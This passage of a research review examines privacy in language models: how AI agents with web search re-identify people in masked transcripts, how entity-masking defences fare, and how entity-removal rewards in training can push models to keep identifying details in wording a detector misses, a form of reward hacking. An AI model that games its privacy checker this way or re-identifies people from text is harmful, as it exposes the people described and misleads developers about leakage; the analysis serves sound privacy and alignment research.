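When the person's name appeared in the search results, the attacker identified them in 91% of cases. Three models with freely downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% of people without searching, from what they had learned in training. Search engines and AI companies therefore can't be relied on to block such attacks.

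Wen and Li then tested several defences on 143 of the transcripts, using 12 of the attacker configurations. They first used Presidio to remove named entities, which is close to what an entity-removal reward teaches. This cut mean accuracy from 75.1% to 62.0%. At least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the transcripts, and the strongest attacker, Kimi K3, reached the same score on its own.

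The 75.1% is arguably the more important number. Before Presidio ran, the transcripts already contained no personal names, and the model that wrote them had been instructed to describe employers and institutions without naming them. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters because there was so little left to mask. Many of these transcripts would probably have scored well under an entity-removal reward that compared them with the facts they came from, yet the average attacker could identify three quarters of the people in them.

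### Why ordinary phrasing gives people away

Wen and Li attribute these links to ordinary phrasing that contains few named entities, such as a description of someone's role together with a project and a length of time.

Suppose that Marta Lind's hospital note included this sentence:

> The patient used to conduct the church choir and lives with her son, who captains the ferry.

The description "a retired choir conductor whose son captains the ferry" contains no named people, places, organisations or dates for a detector to mark, and each detail is common on its own. But the town of Norvik probably has only one woman who fits it, and everyone there knows who she is. If the local paper once ran a story about her, a stranger could find it by entering the description into a search tool.

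Rewording the sentence wouldn't help much, because "she led the singing at church" still describes the same woman. When Wen and Li paraphrased the transcripts after masking them, several attackers could still identify about two thirds of the subjects. The table gives the results for all their changes to the text.

| Change to the transcripts | Characters changed | Mean accuracy | Best single attacker |
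| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Mask named entities, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Paraphrase the passages that helped attackers | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Remove the passages that helped attackers | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Wen and Li kept records of earlier attacks to find the passages that had helped attackers. A language model reviewed what each attacker had searched for and found, then marked the words in the transcript that had led there. Wen and Li then trained a small model to mark such passages by itself, keeping the 143 test transcripts out of its training. On those transcripts, 77% of the text the small model marked overlapped with the larger model's choices, compared with 20% before training.

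Removing these passages lowered mean accuracy to 35.1%. This is much better than entity masking, but it also removed about six times as much text, so some of the improvement may come from deleting more. Choosing better passages to remove probably accounts for a good part of it, since paraphrasing the marked passages changed less text than masking and paraphrasing the transcripts and worked nearly as well. Nobody has shown that the small model would work on other kinds of documents or against attackers it hadn't learned from.

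Replacing true details with false ones did slightly better with fewer changes, but a hospital can hardly put invented facts into a patient's record. The false details also failed to mislead several attackers, who noticed the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and kept their correct identifications.

Wen and Li also tried a defence that left the text unchanged and told the attacker to respect privacy. Mean accuracy fell to 21.6%, but anyone who wants a name can leave the instruction out.

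### Attackers who already hold some of the facts

The attackers in AgentDoxx had no information about their targets beyond the transcript, the web and whatever they had memorised. A hospital also has to consider people who know a patient or can get related documents.

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) gave an attacker three facts from each original record, reworded so that a simple text search wouldn't find them. The attacker picked the sanitised record that best fitted these facts, and a language model judged how much of the original record's information it contained. After a commercial tool had removed personal identifiers from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with descriptions of patients, the attacker could still infer 74% of the information. For artificial records from a model trained on the originals, the figure was 48%.

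The result shows that an acquaintance who knows three facts about a patient can read the rest of the patient's record if those facts lead to the right one. The 74% is not the share of patients identified, because MedQA's patients come from exam questions and the attack linked descriptions to records without naming anyone. A wrong record can also count as a partial leak if it describes a similar patient. And a medical dataset has to keep most of its medical information to be useful for research.

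Other attacks try to recover the masked text. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, built a system that searches background documents for relevant passages and uses them to guess each masked item in turn. They tested it on Wikipedia biographies, court judgments and 298 artificial clinical notes about 85 invented patients.

How well this works depends mostly on which background documents the system has. On Wikipedia, the system exactly recovered 80% of the masked items when the collection included the original biography, but only 6% to 10% otherwise. For the clinical notes, the better of the two models recovered 18% with no background documents. This rose to 42% when it had the other notes unmasked, including notes on the same patients, and to 91% when it also had the original note. The risk of releasing a masked note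 therefore depends partly on who has seen the rest of the patient's file.

Even with none of the masks filled in, a second model that ranked the 85 patients by how well they fitted a note placed the right one in its top ten 57% of the time. Random guessing would do so 12% of the time. Charpentier and Lison caution that artificial notes may contain giveaways that real ones lack.

A follow-up paper, *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), used a model that reasons at length before answering, and combined its guesses from several attempts. On court judgments, the share of masked items recovered rose from 45% to 57% when the attacker had the originals, and from 12% to 15% when it had only general background documents. Better reasoning seems to help most when the answer is somewhere in the attacker's files.

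An attacker with access to the originals may be able to use the kind of phrase search that Lison and Anderson set out to block, instead of guessing. For example, someone who knows that a hospital treated a particular person for a rare disease could search its released notes for the name of the disease.

When Lison and Anderson had a language model rewrite court judgments without telling it which phrases to change, about 60% of the phrases that pointed to a single source survived. When they told it which ones to change, nearly all of them disappeared. But when the model changed only the phrases that were rare by themselves, 43% of the revealing phrases and combinations of phrases remained. In a separate test, they had to delete about half the words in a judgment before it could no longer be matched to the original by meaning.

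### Who the figures describe

Nearly all the people in the tests against named targets had left unusually clear traces online. The Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their real names, which Lermen and colleagues say probably makes them easier to identify than most. The people in AgentDoxx had introduced themselves to the public and linked to pages about their work. Even within AgentDoxx, identification rates varied a lot by occupation. Counting only confident guesses, attackers identified on average 51% of professors and 6% of actors. Professors have publication lists that are easy to search and point to one person, while actors share their credits with large casts.

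Wen and Li chose the 143 transcripts in the masking experiment from those that at least one attacker had already solved, so the 85.3% is a share of people already known to be identifiable. The sample also seems to lean towards easy cases. Together, the attackers had solved 506 of the 822 transcripts, and the best single attacker had solved at most 78% of those 506. On the 143, the best attackers scored 97% before any masking. The experiment is therefore useful for comparing defences, but not for estimating how often masking fails in general.

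Attackers also name the wrong people, which can harm someone who has nothing to do with the text. In AgentDoxx, the six strongest configurations with web search were right about only 18% to 45% of the names they proposed. Keeping only the names a model was confident about raised this to between 89% and 97%. An attacker can filter out most of the errors this way, though some weaker models gave unreliable confidence ratings.

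Precision may also be lower in real use than in a test. In the main experiments by Lermen and colleagues, every target had a true match in the pool. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 accounts under those conditions and names 500 people correctly and 55 incorrectly, for a precision of 90%. If only 100 of the account holders were in the pool, and the attacker made wrong guesses at the same rate, about 50 names would be correct and 55 would be wrong, so precision would be below 50%.

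The closest thing to an estimate for people with ordinary jobs and a modest online presence comes from Wen and Li's own attack on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews. They accepted a match only if repeated runs consistently identified the same person, which happened for 43 interviews (3.4%). The rate was higher for scientists than for the general workforce or creative professionals. The matches couldn't be checked against known identities, so some may be wrong, and a stronger model might find people that this one missed.

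Even that figure covers only strangers using a search engine. Marta Lind is 81 and may never have appeared on a web page, in which case a model searching for her would find little, but her neighbours wouldn't need to search. None of these studies tested whether relatives, colleagues or neighbours could recognise someone in a masked text. Xin et al. only approximated such a test by giving their attacker three true facts.

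## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for removing entities?

Running a detector over a finished text masks whatever the detector finds. Training a model against the detector can also reinforce outputs that keep a detail in a form the detector misses. How much this happens depends on the reward design, and published designs vary considerably.

### Three published rewards

| System | Reward | What counts as private |
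| --- | --- | --- |
| Shi and colleagues | Weighted sum of five terms, one of which is minus the share of source entities repeated | Names of people, places, organisations, products and the like |
| Privacy-R1, by Hui and colleagues | TaskGain − λ × (PrivacyLeak)² | Listed personal details, such as names, clinics, dates and record numbers |
| Eraser4RAG, by Wang and colleagues | r_pub × e^(−p × r_pri) | In training, a random selection of facts; in use, whatever the data holder lists |

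The system by Shi and colleagues rewrites reviews and tweets. Besides the entity penalty, its reward has terms for meaning, length, format and writing style. The style term should make the author harder to recognise.

Privacy-R1 sends each sentence of a user's request, unchanged, to either a trusted local model or an outside company's stronger one. TaskGain is 1 if the final answer is at least as good as the outside model's answer to the full request, and 0 otherwise. PrivacyLeak is the share of the listed details that reaches the outside company, and λ, normally 5, sets how heavily a leak is penalized.

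Suppose a patient's message contains five listed details. The penalty for sending two of them is 5 × (2/5)² = 0.8. If sending them turns a poor answer into a good one, the reward rises from 0 to 0.2, so training favours sending them. The penalty is the same whether the two details are the patient's name and record number or the clinic and a date.

The formula does reduce the leakage it measures. Hui and colleagues report that raising λ from 1 to 20 cut average leakage from 15.5% to 1.2%, while the share of good answers fell from 90.1% to 79.2%. Squaring the leakage in the penalty reduced the share of test cases in which the system leaked more than 80% of the details from 16.2% to 1.1%, with answers about equally good. Hui and colleagues describe the system as a way to reduce risk and advise against using it where any exposure would be unacceptable.

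Eraser4RAG rewrites documents that another model will use to answer questions. It breaks each document into facts of the form "James Cook, participated in, Seven Years' War". The reward multiplies r_pub, the share of public facts that survive the rewrite, by a penalty based on r_pri, the share of private facts that survive. The number p sets the strength of the penalty and rises from 20 to 40 during training. At p = 20, keeping a tenth of the private facts multiplies the reward by e^(−2), or about 0.14. An empty document scores zero because its r_pub is zero.

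This is the most flexible of the three definitions of privacy. Wang and colleagues point out that a celebrity's birthday is public and a teenager's is not, so they train the model on random selections of facts. This teaches it to remove whichever facts are on the list it is given, but someone still has to write that list.

On four sets of questions and documents, Eraser4RAG kept 11% to 15% of the private facts and 44% to 48% of the public ones. Wang and colleagues then tested a language model on questions with private answers, using only those it could answer before the rewriting. It still got 37% right. The documents came from Wikipedia, so the model may have known some answers from its training. Some private pairs, such as a person and a place, also remained connected through facts in other documents. This happened to between 21% and 33% of private pairs in the document sets prone to it.

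In one of their examples, the rewritten biography of James Cook no longer mentions the Seven Years' War, but a reader could still infer that he fought in it. The biography still includes that he joined the Royal Navy in 1755 and "saw action", and the war began in 1756.

### Fewer entities, but a recognisable author

Shi and colleagues compared their model with three other rewriting methods. Stylemix changes sentence structure and word choice, DIPPER paraphrases, and DP-MLM replaces words partly at random to meet a formal privacy standard. A classifier then predicted which of ten people had written each Yelp review and whether each tweet was written by a man or a woman.

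The table gives the classifier's F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Guessing among ten authors would score about 0.1. Entity match is the share of source entities that reappear in the rewrite. The entity penalty is the negative of this share.

| Method | Yelp: entity match | Yelp: author F1 | Twitter: entity match | Twitter: gender F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
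| Stylemix | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| DIPPER | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DP-MLM | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Shi and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.36 |

DP-MLM repeats about a quarter as many entities as Stylemix on Yelp, but a classifier can identify who wrote the reviews almost as easily. The result is similar for IMDb film reviews. On Twitter, among the three older methods, those that repeat fewer entities let a classifier predict gender more accurately. These methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing entities, but it suggests that entity match is a poor guide to whether a classifier can recognise the author.

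The trained model did better on both measures, but the results don't show how much the entity penalty contributed. The reward also had a style term, and the prompt included instructions to hide all personal attributes and change the writing style. When Shi and colleagues added the parts of their system one at a time, reinforcement learning lowered author F1 on Yelp from 0.75 to 0.62, and a memory of earlier writing styles later lowered it from 0.61 to 0.55. The entity penalty may have contributed to the first drop, but they didn't test a version that left out only that term.

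With only 8% of the entities left, the classifier still scores 0.51, far better than guessing. (The gender score of 0.36 is close to the 0.33 a classifier would get by giving every tweet the same label, if the sexes are equally common.) The paper also describes the test inconsistently. In one passage the classifier is tested on rewritten reviews, and in another it is trained on rewritten reviews and tested on the originals.

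The style of Marta Lind's hospital note would point to the doctor who wrote it rather than to Lind, the patient. The facts that the detector misses matter more for her privacy.

### What detectors miss

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 artificial records containing 51 types of personal information in 25 languages. Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items, which include health conditions, religion and dates of birth. It found 23% of details written in full and 2% of those written only in part, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number.

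Language models did much better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the five, found 77% of the most sensitive items and 84% of the partial ones. Its overall F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.51 for OpenAI's Privacy Filter and 0.20 for Presidio. Privacy Filter had 98% recall on another benchmark that was closer to its own categories.

This was a hard test, and Vats and colleagues caution that sensitive facts may be easier to spot in artificial text than in real records. Their ranking also reflects how legally sensitive a fact is more than how likely it is to identify someone. It puts city and job title in the lowest tier, though these may be enough to identify someone in a small town.

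Results on real documents are also uneven. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) examined 400,000 scanned pages that tobacco companies had released through litigation. They looked for eleven types of sensitive information and tested Presidio and commercial detectors from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Only two types, age and US Social Security number, were detectable by all four tools, and seven were detectable by none. Recall for Social Security numbers, which have a fixed format, ranged from 97% for Presidio to 70% for Microsoft's service.

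Larson and Leach therefore relied on human annotators, who found sensitive information on 15,956 pages. The annotators didn't mark people's names, which appear on letterheads and distribution lists throughout the collection. Larson and Leach consider a name a risk mainly when it occurs beside something like a Social Security number or a date of birth. An entity-removal reward deducts the same amount for a name whether or not it occurs beside such information.

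### How training turns scattered misses into a habit

During training, a model gets a higher score whenever the detector misses a detail, so wording that the detector misses becomes more common. In ordinary text, the detector's misses are scattered because the writers weren't choosing their words to get past it.

Suppose a model that rewrites Marta Lind's note gives the admission date as "3 March 2026" in 90% of its outputs and as "the first week of March" in 10%, so the odds of the vaguer wording are 1 to 9. The reward penalises the exact date, which the detector catches, but not the vaguer one, which it misses. If each round of training doubles the odds of the vaguer wording, they reach 1,024 to 9 after ten rounds, and about 99% of the outputs use it. The same detector then catches about 1% of the dates instead of 90%.

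A model can learn to exploit a detector's misses only if they depend on the wording. If the detector missed one date in ten purely by chance, no way of writing a date would score better on average, and the model would have nothing to exploit. But real misses follow patterns. Presidio, for example, has trouble with partial names, so a model could learn to write "M. Lind" instead of the full name.

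The model could also raise its score honestly, by leaving the date out. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied this kind of competition for automatic checkers that accept every correct answer and some wrong ones. If the checker accepts a share p of the outputs, and a share q of those are wrong, then the share of correct outputs is

p × (1 − q)

The average reward equals p, the share of outputs accepted, so it doesn't depend on q, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 during training while q rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The average reward nearly doubles, but the share of all outputs that are accepted and correct falls from 0.40 to 0.36.

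Moya and colleagues show that q can rise or fall. It tends to rise when updates that make correct outputs more likely increase the probability of wrong outputs even more. As wrong outputs become more common, they also influence later updates more, which can reinforce the trend. When Moya and colleagues trained a language model with a flawed checker, the reward rose while correctness fell.

In a privacy reward, the usefulness terms favor evasive wording over omission. Omitting the date loses information, while "the first week of March" keeps most of it, so the evasive wording gets the higher total reward.

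Developers can't detect the problem from the scores. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete training record would look the same whether or not some of the accepted outputs were wrong, because the checker gives correct and incorrect accepted outputs the same score. To detect the errors, someone has to check some of the accepted outputs in another way.

### An experiment with a list of forbidden strings

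Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, studied unlearning, which means training a model to stop revealing facts about a chosen subject. One of their rewards closely resembles entity removal, since it favoured answers that contained none of the strings on a list. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with GRPO, after a short warm-up that taught the models to answer in more general terms. A separate language model then judged the trained models' answers to new questions.

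| Model size (parameters) | Answers that refused or avoided the topic | Answers that still revealed target facts by meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 98% | 3% |
| 1.5 billion | 99% | 1% |
| 3 billion | 73% | 33% |
| 7 billion | 18% | 50% |

These are medians across ten subjects. Before any training, the models revealed target facts in nearly every answer, so the reward reduced leakage. But the two smallest models leaked less because their answers contained almost nothing useful, and the largest still revealed the facts in half its answers. Balbastre and colleagues note that aliases and paraphrases may pass the string check.

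They also tried adding a penalty for refusals. Some models trained without the warm-up responded with general remarks about AI policy, which the refusal detector classified as proper answers. The standard benchmark for the task didn't reveal such differences well. For the 3-billion-parameter models, it showed less retained knowledge for all four rewards they compared, including one that simply taught the model to refuse.

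The experiment is limited evidence about anonymisation because the models answered questions from memory and nobody tried to identify a person from the answers.

### Five rewrites of Marta Lind's note

The same choices come up in rewriting a hospital note. As before, the detector marks Marta Lind's name, the town, the hospital and the date, but not her age, and the reward counts only exact repeats. Here are five possible rewrites, starting with an exact copy of the source:

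- **Copied:** Marta Lind, 81, from Norvik, was admitted to Norvik General on 3 March 2026 after a fall.
- **Masked:** [NAME], 81, from [TOWN], was admitted to [HOSPITAL] on [DATE] after a fall.
- **Paraphrased:** An 81-year-old from the ferry town of 4,000 was admitted in the first week of March after a fall.
- **Empty:** a blank page.
- **Substituted:** Jonas Berg, 81, from Sandvik, was admitted to Sandvik General on 9 May 2026 after a fall.

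The copy scores −1 and all the others score 0, the maximum.

Designers break the tie by also rewarding similarity to the source. A simple similarity score gives one point for each of the note's six facts that the output keeps: who the patient is, her age, her town, the hospital, the date and the cause. A vaguer statement of a fact earns half a point, and a false one earns nothing.

| Rewrite | Entity score | Share of facts kept | Total |
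| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied | −1 | 6/6 | 0 |
| Masked | 0 | 2/6 | 0.33 |
| Paraphrased | 0 | 3/6 | 0.50 |
| Empty | 0 | 0/6 | 0 |
| Substituted | 0 | 2/6 | 0.33 |

The paraphrase wins because it keeps the age and hints at the town and the date. Those details also make it the most identifying of the four rewrites that tied. Under the assumptions used earlier for Norvik, there is an 89% chance that no other resident fits the paraphrase. The masked note gives neither the town nor the date, and at the same admission rate, Norvik alone would have about six admissions of 81-year-olds a year.

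Changing the weights doesn't help much. The paraphrase scores highest until the weight on similarity exceeds twice the weight on entities, and after that an exact copy of the original scores highest.

A different similarity measure could change which rewrite scores higher. Shi and colleagues use BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word using a language model's representation of each word. It might well give the substituted note the higher score, because that note keeps nearly all the original wording. Their published examples include both kinds of rewrite. In one, a Yelp reviewer's "Old Metairie" becomes "the Oakwood district". In another, a summer in Brooklyn in 2002 becomes a summer "in the early 2000s" in "a northeastern city", which is much vaguer than the Norvik paraphrase.

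Replacing sensitive details with invented ones can be sensible. Larson and Leach did this in their scanned pages, partly because a reader then can't tell whether a detail the annotators missed is real. But the reward doesn't distinguish an invented name from a real one. If Jonas Berg is an actual patient, the rewrite removes Marta Lind's name but falsely attributes her fall to him.

### Would a better detector fix this?

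Crude detectors and short lists seem partly to blame for these failures. Balbastre and colleagues also trained models with a reward from a language model that judged whether each answer was useful and free of target facts. Leakage by meaning then fell to between 1% and 3% at every model size, and nearly all the answers were useful at a general level. They measured this with a different judge from the one used in training.

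A similar change would fix the ranking of the five rewrites. Suppose the detector also marks ages, which gives the note five entities, and the reward compares meanings as well as strings. The paraphrase now repeats three of the five entities, and its total falls from 0.50 to −0.10. The masked note repeats only the age, so its total is 0.13, higher than the copy or the blank page. A better detector would also catch "M. Lind" and most Social Security numbers.

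But the substituted note also gets 0.13. Better detection doesn't separate it from the masked note, because the age is the only source entity the substituted note repeats. The reward could penalise every name in the output, but then it would also penalise harmless invented ones.

Training also amplifies whatever errors remain. If the missed wording for the date started in 1% of outputs instead of 10%, and training still doubled its odds each round, it would need only three or four more rounds to become as common as if it had started at 10%. Training is less likely to pick up the rarer wording, though, because a model can't learn from an output it never produces. A group of 16 outputs would have a 15% chance of containing the rarer wording at least once, compared with 81% for the more common one. Without the warm-up, most of the larger models that Balbastre and colleagues trained learned little,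 because nearly all their answers revealed the target facts and so got the same score.

To catch "a retired choir conductor whose son captains the ferry", the list of entities to remove would have to include former jobs, hobbies, relatives and relatives' jobs. Each of these details is harmless in most notes, and Pilán and colleagues found that no list of identifying details can be complete. As the list grows, the highest-scoring outputs contain less and less information and become less useful. A longer list would still give every item equal weight.

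Instead of using entity lists, a designer could base the reward on whether an attacker model can identify the patient. A model in training can exploit weaknesses in this kind of reward too, and *GRASP* (2026) describes several design choices meant to prevent this.

### Is this reward hacking?

Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor results on the goal it stands in for. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) formally defines a reward as hackable if a model could behave in two ways, A and B, where A scores higher on the reward but B is better by the true goal.

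Entity removal meets this definition. A model that always wrote the Norvik paraphrase would score higher than one that always named the town but gave only the month. But the earlier calculation showed that the paraphrase is more likely to identify Marta Lind to a local reader.

However, the definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a model can behave in any way, including at random, every reward is hackable unless it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true goal does, or unless either the reward or the true goal gives every behaviour the same score. They stress that being hackable is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

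*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test, under which hacking occurs when the trained model does worse on the true goal than the model it started from. If the true goal is privacy alone, none of these experiments shows that entity-removal training causes hacking. Authors became harder to identify after Shi and colleagues trained their model, and leakage fell in the models that Balbastre and colleagues trained. If the goal also includes useful answers, the two smallest of those models arguably got worse.

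The evidence for the individual failures also varies:

| What the model might learn | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| To say little or nothing | Demonstrated by Balbastre and colleagues in small models. Wang and colleagues also saw too much deletion when they dropped public facts from their reward. |
| To keep a fact in other words | Demonstrated by Balbastre and colleagues in larger models, but for unlearning and not for anonymisation. |
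| To prefer wordings that a detector misses | Derived from measured detector errors. Moya and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism with a different kind of checker. |
| To attribute the facts to another real person | Derived from the formula. |
| To keep common details that identify someone in combination | Derived from the formula. Wen and Li showed that such details identify people after masking, but they didn't train a model to remove entities. |

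## When is a name or a date appropriate to include?

Entity-removal rewards can also penalise names, dates and other details that the reader needs, even when including them harms nobody. A specialist who receives a referral has to know when the patient started a drug. A summary of a planning decision should name the mayor who signed it, and a delivery form is useless without the customer's address.

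*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an aid worker asks an AI assistant to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra rations, with their registration numbers and family sizes. The assistant's records also contain notes from a malnutrition screening. Claude Opus 4.7 copied these notes into the email, including children's arm measurements and a mother's swollen legs. The officer needed the names but not the medical notes. A typical detector would mark the names and miss the swollen legs, so a reward based on entity counts would penalize the names but not that medical detail.

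Removing too much can make a model's answers less accurate. *Need to Know* tested GPT-4o on medical exam questions with irrelevant private details added. GPT-4o answered 79.5% correctly from the full text, but only 64.2% after Presidio masked it. About 95% of the details needed for the answers were still there, so losing even a few may be enough to make an answer wrong.

### Contextual integrity

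The theory of contextual integrity explains why a list of entity types can't settle such cases. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy (Nissenbaum, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, 2019). A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social setting, such as healthcare, education or friendship. On this view, tenants give up no privacy when they show landlords proof of income, and nor do lawyers when they share their qualifications with clients, who expect it.

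Nissenbaum describes each flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms of the disclosure, such as in confidence, with consent, as required by law or for sale). According to *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), changing any one of the five can change what people expect.

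Suppose Marta Lind's medical note contains this sentence:

> Marta Lind started a blood thinner on 12 January 2026 and fell on 3 March.

Her doctor could send it to a specialist or to a company that sells stairlifts.

| Parameter | Referral | Sales lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Her hospital doctor | Her hospital doctor |
| Subject | Marta Lind | Marta Lind |
| Type of information | Medication, a fall and their dates | Medication, a fall and their dates |
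| Recipient | A specialist at a falls clinic | A stairlift company |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her treatment | For a fee, without her consent |
| Verdict | Appropriate | Inappropriate |

The specialist needs her name to find the right file. The dates show that she was already taking a blood thinner when she fell, which matters because blood thinners make bleeding after a fall more dangerous. The company has no right to any of this information.

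A score computed from the text alone can't encourage the sentence in the referral and discourage it in the sales lead, because the sentence gets the same score in both. A better entity detector doesn't change this, and neither does comparing the output with the source text, since the source is also the same in both cases.

A designer can avoid this problem by using the reward in only one setting. Nissenbaum accepts that we can leave out some parameters when the circumstances fix them. If a hospital trains a model only to prepare notes for outside researchers, who never need patients' names, penalising every patient's name is reasonable, though the same model would be a poor choice for writing referrals, which do need them.

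The other option is to make the recipient an input to the reward. Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Candour*, did this with clinical records and three roles: administrative staff, clinical support staff and medical staff. The model sees the whole record and the reader's role, and the reward penalises revealing facts that the role may not see, even in paraphrase. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, training cut the share of answers that leaked from 58% to 10% and raised the share that were both correct and free of leaks from 36% to 86%. A smaller Llama model improved much less, with leaks falling from 45% to 38%.

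In a similar experiment with invented business records, Srivastav and colleagues removed the part of the reward that set a suitable level of detail for each role. The model then largely stopped adapting its answers to the reader. It wrote about 51 words for an intern and 62 for an executive, compared with 98 and 376 under the full reward.

### Learning from people's judgements

Someone still has to decide what is appropriate to include for each recipient. Tamber and colleagues asked 599 people to make such judgments. The researchers used language models to invent 1,350 situations in which an assistant sends a message for a user, and kept only those in which at least one of two draft messages seemed to leak something. Each participant read the situation, the user's instruction and both drafts. They marked whether each draft leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed,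 chose the better draft and explained why.

Pairs of participants agreed on 78% of leak labels and 76% of omission labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56 for leaks but only 0.12 for omissions. The kappa for omissions is low partly because participants marked few of them, which makes agreement by chance likely. Participants also saw only the two drafts, not the full records, so they could easily miss something both drafts left out.

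To turn the labels into a reward, Tamber and colleagues had the model in training write four new messages for the same situation. A judge model read the participants' labels and explanations for the two original drafts, then compared the new messages in pairs, scoring each pair from −2 to +2. Each message's reward was its average margin over the other three. To discourage near-empty messages, they deducted up to 4 points from any message less than half as long as the original drafts.

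They also trained the same models with an older reward that is closer to entity removal. It checks for listed strings, giving credit for those the task needs and deducting for forbidden ones. The table shows results on 200 new situations. A message is clean if it neither leaks nor omits anything.

| Model | Training reward | Leaks | Omissions | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 63% | 49% | 19% |
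| | Listed strings | 45% | 54% | 24% |
| | Human labels | 41% | 52% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 75% | 41% | 13% |
| | Listed strings | 43% | 54% | 26% |
| | Human labels | 41% | 49% | 28% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | None | 56% | 53% | 19% |
| | Listed strings | 38% | 62% | 22% |
| | Human labels | 29% | 51% | 33% |

The string reward cut leaks substantially, but all three models then omitted more of what the task needed. The human labels led to fewer leaks and fewer omissions than the string reward, although omissions still rose in both Qwen models. Training also used different situations for the two rewards, which may explain some of the gap.

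In 28 of 729 training examples, the string lists both required and forbade the same string. One example, about a hotel booking, listed "250 attendees" as a permitted fact about the participants and as a forbidden fact about the preparations.

Even the best of these small models wrote a clean message only a third of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5 without this training. It's also unclear how well the training carries over to other settings. The trained Nemotron model leaked less on two other benchmarks. But *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tested it as an assistant shared by a team, and it disclosed 76% of the details that were inappropriate for the task, compared with 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gupta and colleagues think this is probably because the trained model is small.

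### Rewarding what the task needs

*Need to Know* applies contextual integrity to a narrower problem, in which a small model on the user's device rewrites a request before sending it to an outside company's stronger model. The recipient is always the same, so a detail is appropriate if the task needs it. A peanut allergy belongs in a request for hiking snacks but not in a request for a program that renames files.

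Each training request comes with two lists: essential details, and sensitive details that the task doesn't need. If any of the unnecessary details survives the rewrite, the reward is −1. Otherwise it is

(share of essential details kept)^α × brevity

The exponent α is between 0 and 1, so the first few details count most. Brevity is 1 up to a target length and then falls as e^(1 − length/target). Without the brevity term, a model could pad its rewrite with text that happened to match essential details.

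Suppose α is 0.5 and a rewrite keeps three of four essential details but runs 20% over the target length. Its reward is 0.75^0.5 × e^(−0.2), or about 0.71. Adding one unnecessary sensitive detail would lower the reward to −1.

The reward counts a detail as leaked if all its main words appear in the rewrite or if a comparison of meanings detects it. It uses both tests because the first can miss a paraphrase and the second can miss a short word copied into a long rewrite.

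Removing the privacy term from the reward raised the share of everyday requests that leaked an unnecessary detail from 8% to 50%. Removing the term for essential details instead lowered that share to 3%, but the model then kept only 30% of the essential details in medical questions, down from 71%.

Presidio left at least one unnecessary sensitive detail in 90% of everyday requests, compared with 8% for the trained model. On medical questions, however, Presidio leaked less often than the trained model (1.8% against 4.2%) and kept more of the essential details (95% against 71%). The private details in those questions had been added artificially, and may have been mostly of types that Presidio recognises. The trained model also sometimes made things up, such as when it added a pet Chihuahua to a question about a child who suddenly turned pale while running.

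*PrivAct* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar all-or-nothing rule, in which helpfulness earns a positive reward only when nothing leaks. Under a formula like Privacy-R1's, a better answer can make up for a small leak, but in PrivAct any leak makes the reward negative, and a leaking response can score even lower if it is more helpful. Cheng and colleagues report that this reduced leakage by up to 12% with about the same helpfulness.

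Such a strict rule depends heavily on which details are listed as sensitive. PrivAct's lists come from an existing benchmark, where an early-2024 language model wrote them. Tamber and colleagues found that these lists often include exactly what the user asked to share. In one case, a woman wants to email a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation, and the list includes her available dates, her questions for the doctor and her partner's family medical history. A model trained on that example would learn to withhold what the clinic needs, as it would under an entity-removal reward.

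### Whose norms?

Critics of contextual integrity object that people disagree about what is appropriate. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), cites the sociologist James Rule, who doubts that conscientious analysts would reach the same conclusions from the same facts. Diamantis adds that this uncertainty would favour companies in court, because they can afford to argue for the norms that suit them. A company has a similar advantage when it trains a model on its own idea of appropriate disclosure, and there no one is required to argue for different norms.

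*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) finds weaknesses in each of the usual sources of labels. Laws don't always match social norms, and surveys of individual preferences can miss the collective side of privacy. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that their participants all spoke fluent English and don't represent users worldwide. They also warn that combining people's judgements into one reward can hide legitimate disagreement.

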